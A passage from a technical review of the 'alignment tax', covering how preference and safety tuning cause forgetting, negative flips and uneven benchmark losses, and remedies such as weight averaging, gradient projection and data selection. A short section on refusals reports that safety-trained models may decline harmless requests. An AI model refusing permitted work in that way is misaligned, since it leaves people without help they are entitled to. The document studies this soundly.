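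*Eureka* (2024), Microsoft's evaluation of leading models, shows how large this noise can be. It gave several models the same 150 IFEval prompts three times. Gemini 1.5 Pro's outcomes differed between runs on 14% of the prompts, although the standard error of its overall score was only 0.44 points. When one run out of three differs, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. So if we had labeled one run "before tuning" and another "after tuning", about 9% of the outcomes would have changed, or nearly 5% in each direction. For GPT-4 1106 Preview, the figure is about 3% in each direction. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large had the same outcomes in all three runs.

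Harmon and colleagues' own results also provide a rough baseline for sampling noise. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training hardly changed it. If so, sampling noise for that model is at most about 1.3% in each direction after the guessing correction, well below the 6.7% that Qwen2.5 32B lost. But INTELLECT-2 started from a strong reasoning model, which probably gives steadier answers than a base model. Running each base model twice and counting the changes would provide a direct baseline.

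Until then, the most reliable evidence is the imbalance between losses and gains. Noise can't explain why Llama lost 25.3% of the culture questions and gained only 3.9%. But that imbalance is the change in the group's score, which an ordinary table of scores by subject would also show. Noise most affects the additional finding, that many answers switched between right and wrong within a group whose score barely changed. In language, Llama lost 10.4% and gained 8.9%, and we can't tell how much of that is noise.

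### Lost knowledge or a failure to show it?

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a question newly wrong without having lost the knowledge needed to answer it. They found clear cases when they read individual answers. Models trained mainly on programming sometimes wrote their answers inside Python code, or gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model for reasoning about code appeared to forget 17.7% of the questions, but some of those answers may have been correct but hard to extract. The version of the paper published at ICLR in 2026 also used a language model to judge the answers, to reduce this problem.

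The base models also saw worked examples in their prompts, which taught them the answer format, while the assistants saw none. Some of the changes may come from this difference, as InstructGPT's results on DROP suggest. Harmon and colleagues found far more apparent forgetting in programming models when the prompts had no examples.

Scores from one sequence of models, corrected for guessing, suggest that the losses in the knowledge group were at least partly reversible. The s1.1 models are Qwen2.5 assistants trained further on a small set of written-out reasoning.

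| Knowledge group | Base model | Assistant | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.9 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.4 | 61.3 | 71.2 |

Because the dataset was small, it more likely helped the models use abilities they still had, such as counting carefully, than retaught them so many answers. The culture group didn't recover in the same way. At 32 billion parameters, its score fell from 78.9 for the base model to 62.1 for the assistant and 56.7 for s1.1.

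### Newly wrong answers after an update

Developers have the same problem when they replace one model with another, and researchers had studied it before Harmon and colleagues did. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), used the term "negative flip" for a question that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Their negative flip rate is the same as F.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai et al., 2022) extended the idea to tasks where the model must produce a structure, such as a graph of a sentence's grammar. It also introduced the negative flip impact, which is the negative flip rate divided by the new model's error rate. This is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model did not make.

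In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues applied these measures to updates of small language models. For each task, they used the same procedure to fit one adapter (a small set of additional weights) to the old model and another to the new one. The last two columns below are calculated from their published results.

| Test and update | Old score | New score | Negative flips | Positive flips | Share of new errors that are flips |
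|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 38% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 46% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 13% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0 | 48.2 | 5.9 | 24.0 | 11% |

On HellaSwag, the score rose by less than 0.2 points, while about a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong and about a tenth from wrong to right. On GSM8K, the new Llama model scored clearly higher than the old one but failed about a third of the problems the old one had solved.

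Random sampling doesn't explain the flips on HellaSwag and PIQA, because Echterhoff and colleagues scored those tests by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Differences between training runs might explain some of them, because two adapters for the same model could reach the same accuracy and still disagree about individual questions. These updates also changed the base models, so the figures don't measure the effect of preference tuning.

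Echterhoff and colleagues also propose measures for changes that don't count as negative flips. One counts questions where the new model gives a different wrong answer, since a user may have learned to work around the old mistake. For summaries, where no answer is simply right or wrong, they count how many have a lower ROUGE score than before. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average ROUGE score on a set of dialogues rose from 32.1 to 32.3, although 49% of the summaries scored lower. This count includes even the smallest decrease, so they also report the average size of the losses.

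To reduce flips, they trained a further adapter for the new model. The adapter is trained to match the new model where it predicts the next token correctly and the old model where it doesn't. On HellaSwag, this cut Llama 2's negative flips by 41%, to 6.1% of the questions, and raised its score to 79.5. Part of the reduction comes from the higher score, because a model with fewer errors has fewer opportunities for flips. But flips also fell as a share of errors, from 38% to 30%.

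*Eureka* reports similar changes in large commercial models. On MMMU, a test with questions about images, GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and in every discipline it did better on about as many questions as it did worse on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus in every discipline of the same test, but did worse on 5% to 15% of the questions in each.

The same set of answers can look better on one metric and worse on another. In the Kitab benchmark, models list books that meet certain conditions, such as a title beginning with a given letter. Eureka counts an answer as better or worse only if its score changed by at least 10 points. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 1106 Preview, 26.4% of the lists got better at meeting the conditions and 17.0% got worse. Completeness, or how many of the qualifying books the model found, improved for 11.5% of the lists and declined for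 20.1%.

The Eureka team gives two reasons to care about such losses even when the average improves. People learn which requests a model handles well and may have to rewrite prompts that used to work. And if other software uses the model's output, new errors can make the whole system worse even though the model itself has improved.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

A single run also can't show whether a model would get the same question right again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

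The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once in four tries, so they did not lack the ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

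Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. However, the errors were concentrated in visual perception tasks, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the results are not an estimate of how often models fail on easy questions in general.

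Kelly and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether preference tuning made any of them less consistent. But the same design would work well for comparing a model before and after tuning. If the model reliably solved all four variants before tuning and repeatedly failed them afterwards, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Repeated tries would also reveal smaller losses. If the model used to answer a question correctly every time and now gets it wrong one time in four, a single run will show no change three times out of four.

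## Why do some tasks lose more than others, and can the losses be repaired?

Preference tuning can affect similar tasks very differently. In an experiment that Yuan published in November 2026, three tasks dealt with the same kind of document and all required short, exactly formatted answers. One lost half a point and another lost 30 points.

### Three similar tasks, three results

Yuan started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 862 examples about the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Preference tuning continued from there. Yuan repeated it with eight random seeds and tested every resulting model on 160 items for each of three tasks:

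- Extraction: read a passage and return the company's stock symbol, the section and the filing date in JSON, a structured data format.
- Tool calls: write a JSON instruction that names the right software function and fills in its details.
- Routing: sort a question into one of five categories by answering with a bare label, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

The preference data consisted of 647 pairs of answers. In 447 of them, the better answer was a detailed explanation of about 200 words, and the worse one was a cut-down version without numbers or dates. In the other 200, both answers were tool calls, and the worse one named the wrong tool. No pair involved extraction or routing.

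The training objective is a variant of DPO. It starts from the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer y of |y| tokens:

ℓ_θ(y) = (1 / |y|) × Σ log π_θ(y_t | the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Averaging matters here because the better answers were usually about twice as long, and with plain sums the model could have learned to separate the pairs by length alone. The implicit reward r(y) is the change in this average since the start of preference tuning. The preference margin compares the rewards of the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l:

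m = β × [ r(y_w) − r(y_l) ]

loss = −log σ(m) − λ × ℓ_θ(y_w)

Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and Yuan set both β and λ to 0.5. The σ term falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.001 at a margin of 7 but never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the margin. The λ term is an SFT loss that keeps the chosen answers likely.

The margin grew to about 7, by which point the model had become roughly a million times less likely, per token, to write the rejected answers. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely, and the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before.

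| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval | Seeds within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed the equivalence test at the 5-point margin that Yuan had fixed in advance. Tool calls narrowly failed because the interval extends to −5.31, so the true loss may be slightly more than 5 points. Routing failed with every seed, losing 16.9 to 45.0 points. The task average of −11.4 is far from the result for any of the three tasks.

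### How the routing loss developed

Yuan also tested the models during training, at step 20 and whenever the margin first reached 1, 3 and 5. These are the mean results for routing over the eight seeds, as percentages of the answers:

| Point in training | Correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Margin 1 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| Margin 3 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
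| Margin 5 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| End (step 180) | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

The largest drop came between margins of 1 and 3, when the models began to invent labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which look right but aren't among the five options. Invented labels later became less common, while wrong choices among the real labels kept increasing. Most of the loss was not a formatting problem. Before preference tuning, the model made errors of any kind on only 6.25% of the items, so wrong choices among the real labels account for at least 19.5 of the 30.2 points lost.

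Extraction appeared to collapse at the same stage, but only under strict scoring. At a margin of 3, the models often wrote a section as "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". Requiring an exact match gave them 61.6%, while treating the two forms as equal gave 98.8%. Yuan had noticed the problem in a pilot run and chosen the more lenient rule before the main experiment.

The experiment covers one small model, and training changed only 0.034% of its parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the preference data, and the better and worse answers are easier to tell apart than most pairs that people judge. Because there was no control run without the SFT term, we can't tell whether the damage came from suppressing the rejected answers, reinforcing the chosen ones, or both.

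### Do tasks unlike the preference data lose most?

Yuan's preferred explanation is the format of the answers. More than two-thirds of the preference pairs rewarded long prose, but routing requires a bare label.

But extraction had no preference pairs either and lost almost nothing, while tool calls had pairs and still lost 3.5 points. Familiar content may have protected extraction. At least 81 of its 160 items involve the same company and filing section as a preference pair, while routing had no such overlap. Format, content and coverage vary together across the three tasks, and three tasks are too few to separate their effects.

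Kim and colleagues tested similarity of content more directly, using a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They sorted the preference pairs into five equal groups by one property, trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group with DPO, and measured the average loss on their five benchmarks. They then repeated this for two other properties. The table shows the average loss in points.

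| Group of pairs | By similarity to benchmark text | By difference in length | By strength of the model's prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Second | 1.43 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.73 | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest | 0.85 | 2.19 | 3.48 |

How closely the preference pairs resembled benchmark text made no clear difference to the loss, although the models learned less about human preferences from the most similar pairs. This is evidence against the simple idea that unfamiliar content causes the loss, but not against Yuan's idea about format, because Kim and colleagues measured similarity by shared vocabulary. A bare label and a long explanation can use the same words.

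The strongest predictor of loss was how much the starting model already favoured one of the two answers. If it already prefers the chosen answer, more training on that pair teaches it little but still changes its parameters. If it strongly prefers the rejected answer, reversing that preference takes a large change. Because these losses are averaged across tasks, they show which pairs do damage but not which tasks are affected.

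### Length and style

The same table supports a role for answer length. Standard DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens, and Kim and colleagues split the resulting margin into two parts:

margin before scaling by β = r̄ × (|y_w| − |y_l|) + (r̄_w − r̄_l) × ℓ̄

Here r̄_w and r̄_l are the average changes in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers, r̄ is the mean of the two, and ℓ̄ is the mean length. When the lengths differ a lot, the first part dominates, and the model can widen the margin without learning what makes one answer better.

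A change of style can also lower a score without any loss of ability. For example, the correct answer to one DROP question is "25 to 44". If a model replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", its answer is correct, but it gets an F1 of 0.5 because recall is 1 and precision is 3/9. This may partly explain why InstructGPT lost more on tasks with written answers than on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and why including examples of short answers in the prompt helped.

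Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Yuan's objective corrected for length, and routing still lost 30 points, mostly because the model chose valid but incorrect labels.

### Overwritten, or harder to reach?

A model stores all its abilities in the same parameters, so training it to be more polite may overwrite some of its ability in French. Or the ability may survive, but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. InstructGPT's results show signs of both. Worked examples in the prompt recovered most of PPO-ptx's loss on DROP but little of PPO's losses on SQuADv2 and translation. The remaining losses are consistent with overwriting but don't prove it, since a different prompt or a little more training might have recovered those scores too.

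Yuan also measured how much the average log-probability of the correct answer fell on each task during preference tuning. It fell by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing, which means the typical probability of a correct token dropped to about 86%, 35% and 23% of its earlier value. Tool calls and routing were damaged to a similar degree by this measure, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points on tool calls and 30 points on routing.

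The likely reason is that the models always chose the most probable token, so a correct answer could become much less probable and still be chosen if it stayed ahead of every alternative. In a tool call, the required structure rules out most alternatives. Over the eight seeds, 35 of the 45 newly wrong tool calls had the wrong stock symbol, which is the one detail the model fills in freely. A routing label has no such structure, and the other four labels are always plausible. Part of the unevenness may therefore come from how close the second-best answer was before training, not from how much damage the training did. Yuan measured the log-probabilities and the accuracy at different numerical precisions, so the comparison is approximate.

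### Refusals

Safety training teaches a model to decline some requests, and the model may then decline harmless ones too. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that alignment often acts on the step between recognizing a sensitive concept and deciding how to respond. If so, a model could lose points on a topic it still knows well.

Sun and colleagues safety-trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The resulting model got a perfect score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, but its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 3.3% to zero and its IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 29.4. A model that refuses nearly everything would get scores like these, but so would a badly damaged one, and the published scores don't count refusals separately. DeepSeek-R1's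 drop on Chinese SimpleQA is ambiguous for the same reason.

Refusals don't explain Yuan's result. The preference data had nothing to do with safety, and the models answered the routing questions with wrong labels.

### Can geometry predict the losses?

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical account of why some tasks lose more than others. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability have their own directions in this space, and that training can shift the model's representations by at most a distance B.

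Suppose training moves the full distance in the safety direction, and α is the angle between that direction and the direction for some task. Then

safety gain = B

change on the task = B × cos α

The task improves below 90 degrees, is unaffected at 90, and at 120 loses half as much as safety gains. Tasks then lose different amounts because their angles differ.

Training can also take a slightly different direction that leaves the task alone. The largest safety gain available at no cost to the task is

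B × sin α = B × √(1 − τ), where τ = cos² α

Young calls τ the tax rate. At 120 degrees, τ is 0.25 and the safety gain possible without any loss on the task is 0.87 × B, so giving up 13% of the gain would avoid the whole loss. Protecting several tasks at once means giving up more of the gain, because each protected task rules out another direction.

If evaluators could measure these angles before training, they would know which tasks were at risk. But squaring the cosine removes its sign, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same tax rate, although the task improves in one case and gets worse in the other. The theory is also untested. Young measured no models, and acknowledges that earlier findings fit the theory but aren't evidence for it, since many other theories would fit them too.

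Young predicts that accidental overlaps between safety and unrelated abilities will shrink as models get larger, because larger models have more room to keep those abilities apart, and that only the intrinsic overlaps will remain. But InstructGPT's PPO losses on SQuADv2, DROP and translation were largest in the largest model. This isn't a clean test of the prediction, because the larger models had more points to lose and the training aimed at more than safety.

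*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six preference methods on three small models, using versions of one dataset. With PPO, SmolLM3's average on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, rose only from 4.84 to 4.94. Its reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.35, but its coding score fell from 4.75 to 3.75. With SimPO, the coding score was 4.80, almost unchanged. Each category has few questions, so some of the variation is probably noise, but the results suggest that the losses depend on the training method as well as the data.

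Sinha and colleagues also found that DPO made it harder for a simple classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers by the internal representations of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Both models' MT-Bench averages still rose slightly, so a change in the representations doesn't necessarily lower the scores.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Training methods also differ in where the answers come from. In on-policy training, such as PPO, the model writes answers and learns from how they score. In off-policy training, such as SFT or ordinary DPO, it learns from a fixed set of answers that it may not have written.

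*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task have moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. On-policy methods, which train on the model's own answers, reached the same performance on the new task with a smaller move. Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in learning from bad answers as well as good ones. To find out which difference mattered, the study compared on-policy and off-policy methods on science questions, each with and without bad answers. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the base model, so the difference came from the source of the answers.

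*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is surprising because, in theory, SFT spreads probability over all the good answers while reinforcement learning concentrates it on a few, which should make reinforcement learning forget more. In a simplified model with bell curves, reinforcement learning did forget more when the starting distribution had a single peak. When the starting distribution had several peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning preserved more.

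These findings help explain how much a model forgets, but not which tasks it gets worse at. On-policy training also doesn't always prevent losses. InstructGPT's PPO model was trained on its own answers, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, and still lost 20.6 points on SQuADv2.

### Averaging the weights

The best-known study of remedies is *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023; published at EMNLP 2024). It used OpenLLaMA-3B, now a very old model, partly because its pretraining data is public. After supervised fine-tuning, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. The study repeated this cycle ten times.

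As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French kept falling. Scores for common sense, measured on four multiple-choice tests, rose at first and then fell. Stopping training early would therefore have limited the losses on reading and translation and might have left a gain on common sense, but the reward would have been lower.

Lin and colleagues compared about eight ways to reduce the losses, including early stopping, LoRA, and penalties for changing the weights. Nearly all of them also lowered the reward. The best compromise generally came from a very simple method, which averages each weight of the model before preference tuning, θ_0, with the same weight afterwards, θ:

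θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_0 + α × θ

Averaging only the first third of the model's layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers handle basic features of language that every task needs. They therefore developed a version with a separate value of α, between 0 and 1, for each third of the layers.

They tried it on Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant built from Mistral 7B with DPO. Scores rose by 1.5 points in reading, 0.7 in translation and 0.2 in common sense, and the model also won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval. The published table omits the scores from before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the original losses these gains recovered.

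A repair fitted to one kind of task may not help with others. When Lin and colleagues used labelled reading-comprehension data to choose the weights in a variant of averaging, the resulting model did poorly on common sense.

### Mixing in older data

Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining text into preference tuning, as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, this beat model averaging on reading but did worse on common sense and translation. The added text came to about 1.6 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the original 1.2 trillion, so it may have included very little text relevant to some abilities. Mixing in pretraining text also had uneven results for InstructGPT, where most of the zero-shot loss on DROP, the worst-hit task, remained.

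### Removing the harmful part of each update

Sun and colleagues published a more targeted remedy in February 2026. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters affects a training loss most. Their method computes gradients on small sets of general data and then removes from each safety update whatever lies along those directions:

g_new = g − Σ_j (g · u_j) × u_j

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, and the u_j are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the general-data gradients. To a first approximation, the remaining update improves safety without affecting performance on the general data. This is much like Young's idea of moving in a direction that doesn't affect a task, except that it changes the parameters rather than the internal representations. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the method recomputes the directions every few steps.

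In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues safety-trained two models using SFT and then DPO, with and without several remedies. The table shows the change from the starting model. The average and the worst task come from their six tests of general capability, and the safety gain is the average over their four safety tests.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Worst task | Safety gain | Qwen2.5 7B: average | Worst task | Safety gain |
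|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.3 | −24.0 (IFEval) | +17.0 | −5.1 | −12.4 (IFEval) | +32.6 |
| Weight averaging | −1.1 | −5.2 (IFEval) | +10.0 | −2.4 | −5.3 (AdvGLUE) | +21.8 |
| Mixing in general data | −1.3 | −8.1 (IFEval) | +6.5 | −2.9 | −7.4 (IFEval) | +18.0 |
| Gradient projection | −1.4 | −9.6 (IFEval) | +17.3 | −1.9 | −5.2 (AdvGLUE) | +32.0 |
| LoRA | −16.6 | −50.5 (IFEval) | +17.4 | −14.1 | −34.9 (IFEval) | +33.5 |

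All the remedies except LoRA helped the worst-hit task as well as the average, but the average makes the repair look larger than it was. In Llama, gradient projection cut the average loss by 77%, but it cut the loss on the worst-hit task, the instruction-following test IFEval, by only 60%. The repaired model still scored 9.6 points lower on IFEval, while a 5-point gain on the science test GPQA raised its average.

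The remedies also differ in how much of the safety gain they preserve. Weight averaging gave Llama the smallest loss on IFEval but preserved only 59% of the safety gain, while gradient projection preserved all of it. If the purpose of the training is safety, this strongly favors projection, despite its larger loss on IFEval.

Projection can also shift a loss from one benchmark to another. In Qwen, it cut the loss on IFEval from 12.4 points to 0.4 but raised the loss on MMLU from 1.4 to 2.9. One reason may be that the method protects mainly what its general data covers. Sun and colleagues tested this with DPO alone on Qwen. Without protection, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.57. Using only truthfulness data brought it back to 3.17 but left IFEval at 61.7, lower than the 63.2 without protection. Using both truthfulness and helpfulness data gave 3.35 on SimpleQA and 63.4 on IFEval. These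 differences are small and are reported without margins of error, but the SimpleQA changes are in the expected direction.

LoRA's results show that a small update can still do considerable damage. LoRA was one of the methods that reduced the losses in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but here it more than doubled the largest loss in both models.

### Does averaging weights reliably reduce forgetting?

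Sun and colleagues' table partly supports Lin and colleagues. Averaging reduced the worst loss in both models, and in Llama it removed 78% of the IFEval loss but also 41% of the safety gain. If averaging had merely undone part of the training, we would expect those two percentages to be similar. But it only reduced Qwen's loss on GPQA from 3.2 points to 3.1.

Harmon and colleagues, who counted forgotten questions, found that merging models doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. This is compatible with the more favourable finding of Lin and colleagues, who compared scores. A merged model that regains its old score by answering different questions correctly will look repaired only when scores are compared. Lin and colleagues also reported averages over groups of tests, which can hide a remaining loss on one of them. Weight averaging is worth trying because it takes very little effort, but developers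 need to test the merged model on each task.

### Choosing the preference data

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed removing the harmful pairs before training. Their method gives each pair a risk score based on the three properties they had tested, then trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The table shows how results changed from the starting model when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to be more helpful. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one.

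| Test | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.56 | −0.56 | −0.32 |
| IFEval | −9.87 | −0.35 | −2.07 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.05 | −0.51 | −0.77 |
| HumanEval | −3.66 | −7.31 | −1.83 |
| GSM8K | −8.64 | −1.74 | +0.69 |
| Average | −5.35 | −2.09 | −0.86 |
| Preference accuracy | +3.76 | +3.16 | +4.61 |

Training on selected pairs instead of all of them cut the worst loss from 9.87 points to 2.07 and the average loss from 5.35 to 0.86. But much of that improvement came from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs led to a loss of only 0.35 points on IFEval, less than training on the selected pairs. The random sample's average loss was larger mainly because its model solved nine fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems than the model trained on selected pairs, a gap small enough that it could be noise. Without HumanEval, the average losses were 0.8 points for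 the random sample and 0.6 for the selected one.

Selecting the training pairs has a clearer benefit for how well the model learns the preferences. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model to be harmless on 5% of the pairs, its benchmark average fell by about one point whether the pairs were selected or random, but preference accuracy rose by 10.8 points with selected pairs and 7.0 with random ones. For this model and dataset, training on all the pairs was worse on both measures than training on the selected 5%, raising preference accuracy by 8.7 points and lowering the benchmark average by 5.4.

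## When does a loss on a few tasks matter?

A loss on a few tasks matters most to the people who do those tasks. It can matter to everyone else if enough of those people switch to a less aligned model. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of loss, called an alignment tax, because it gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but more capable on the affected tasks. They worried more that developers might leave much more capable future systems unaligned if alignment reduced performance too much.

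In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines several companies with equally capable base models, one of which aligns its model more closely but loses performance on capability X. Customers who care about X then have a reason to move to a competitor. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, much like charging 10% more than everyone else. Switching is especially easy for customers whose software calls a model on the company's servers through an API.

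The argument only works if those customers notice the loss, the loss outweighs what they gained from the same training, and a less aligned model does better. It is also weaker when models don't compete for customers. Leike gives the example of a company that uses AI for alignment research. If computing for that research costs 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11% of the development cost, which the company might well accept.

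### Weighting tasks by use

Suppose task i makes up a share w_i of a customer's work, and the shares add up to 1. The customer should then expect a change of

w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_K d_K

This equals the published task average, d̄, if the customer does all K tasks equally often. Otherwise, it differs from the average by

Σ (w_i − 1/K) × (d_i − d̄)

so the customer does worse than the average suggests if the work is concentrated on tasks with below-average changes. For PPO-ptx's zero-shot scores, the result can be anything from −12.3 to +10.5 points, depending on the customer.

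The table compares a translation firm with two invented customers who also need a model to answer questions from documents (as in DROP) and judge whether a statement follows from a passage (as in RTE).

| Customer | Translation | DROP | RTE | Zero-shot change | Few-shot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation firm | 100% | 0% | 0% | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| Mixed use | 20% | 30% | 50% | +0.6 | +6.3 |
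| Mixed use, more reading | 20% | 40% | 40% | −1.6 | +4.6 |

The published zero-shot average of −1.2 is wrong for all three customers. Moving a tenth of the mixed-use customer's work from RTE to DROP turns a gain of 0.6 into a loss. That gain is also too small to rely on, because RTE is a small test and adds about 2 points of standard error to this customer's result.

Real use is spread very unevenly across tasks. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's. These are totals for each company's models, and a single customer's use may be even more concentrated.

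Each customer also decides separately whether to stay, so one customer's gain doesn't keep another from leaving. If 90 customers gain 2 points each and 10 lose 10 points each, the average gain is 0.8 points, but 10 customers have a reason to switch.

### Is the tax negative overall?

One reply is that preference tuning makes models so much more useful that the gains outweigh the losses on a few tasks. OpenAI's contractors usually preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and customers seemed to agree. VentureBeat reported that about half of OpenAI's API traffic went through InstructGPT before it became the default. We don't know why the other half used other models. Some customers may have found GPT-3 better for their tasks or may not have tried InstructGPT.

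*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an online forum, points out that all the leading AI companies use RLHF, probably to compete rather than out of fear of disaster. A commenter objected that RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, that rewarding only helpfulness would probably not make a model less capable, and that users often complain about refusals. The essay's authors replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, a difference that goes far beyond refusals.

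Both points can be true, because they compare GPT-4 with different alternatives. A tuned model is more useful than its base model, but few customers choose between those two today. A competitor can train its model to be helpful and leave out the safety training. The essay's evidence doesn't show that the safer model would win that comparison.

Some recent commentary supports the idea that customers pay partly for alignment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and finds that most feedback has been negative. This is one commentator's summary of reactions and doesn't measure how much people use the model.

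Even a clearly negative overall tax wouldn't help the translation firm, which gets nothing from a model's better brainstorming.

### Would a better prompt or a better test remove the loss?

The few-shot column in the table shows that adding examples to the prompt fixes the problem for the two mixed-use customers, mainly because most of the DROP loss disappears. The translation firm would still be worse off, since PPO-ptx scored 36.8 with fifteen example translations in the prompt, below the 38.9 that GPT-3 scored without any. Longer prompts also cost more, because companies usually charge for the text a customer sends.

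Another reply is that a model that scores lower on an old benchmark may not be worse in use. OpenAI argued in its 2022 announcement that academic language tasks don't fully represent how people use these models. The translation firm's loss of 4.6 BLEU points could reflect different wording rather than more mistakes. To find out, the firm could measure how long its editors take to correct each model's drafts.

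But by the same reasoning, customers can lose something that the usual benchmarks don't measure. In January 2026, users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was hard to read. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the company had "screwed that up". He attributed the problem to OpenAI having put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, so this isn't evidence of a loss from preference tuning. It does show that people can notice a loss while a model is improving at the skills its developer concentrated on.

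### Can customers use something else?

A customer who gets worse results from the new model can keep the old one, choose another or fine-tune their own. OpenAI let customers continue to use GPT-3 after InstructGPT became the default, according to Fortune (2022). These options protect the customer, but the adoption argument is that such losses lead customers to move to less aligned models. The options would answer that argument only if the alternative were equally well aligned.

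Customers don't have to choose just one model, either. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that people adopt better models within weeks but also that some applications use several at once. A customer who sends each task to whichever of two models does it better can expect a change of

w_1 × max(d_1, 0) + … + w_K × max(d_K, 0)

This raises the mixed-use customer's zero-shot gain from 0.6 to about 5.3 points. The translation firm avoids its loss by staying with GPT-3. No customer is worse off, but the less aligned model remains in use for the tasks where alignment lowered scores the most.

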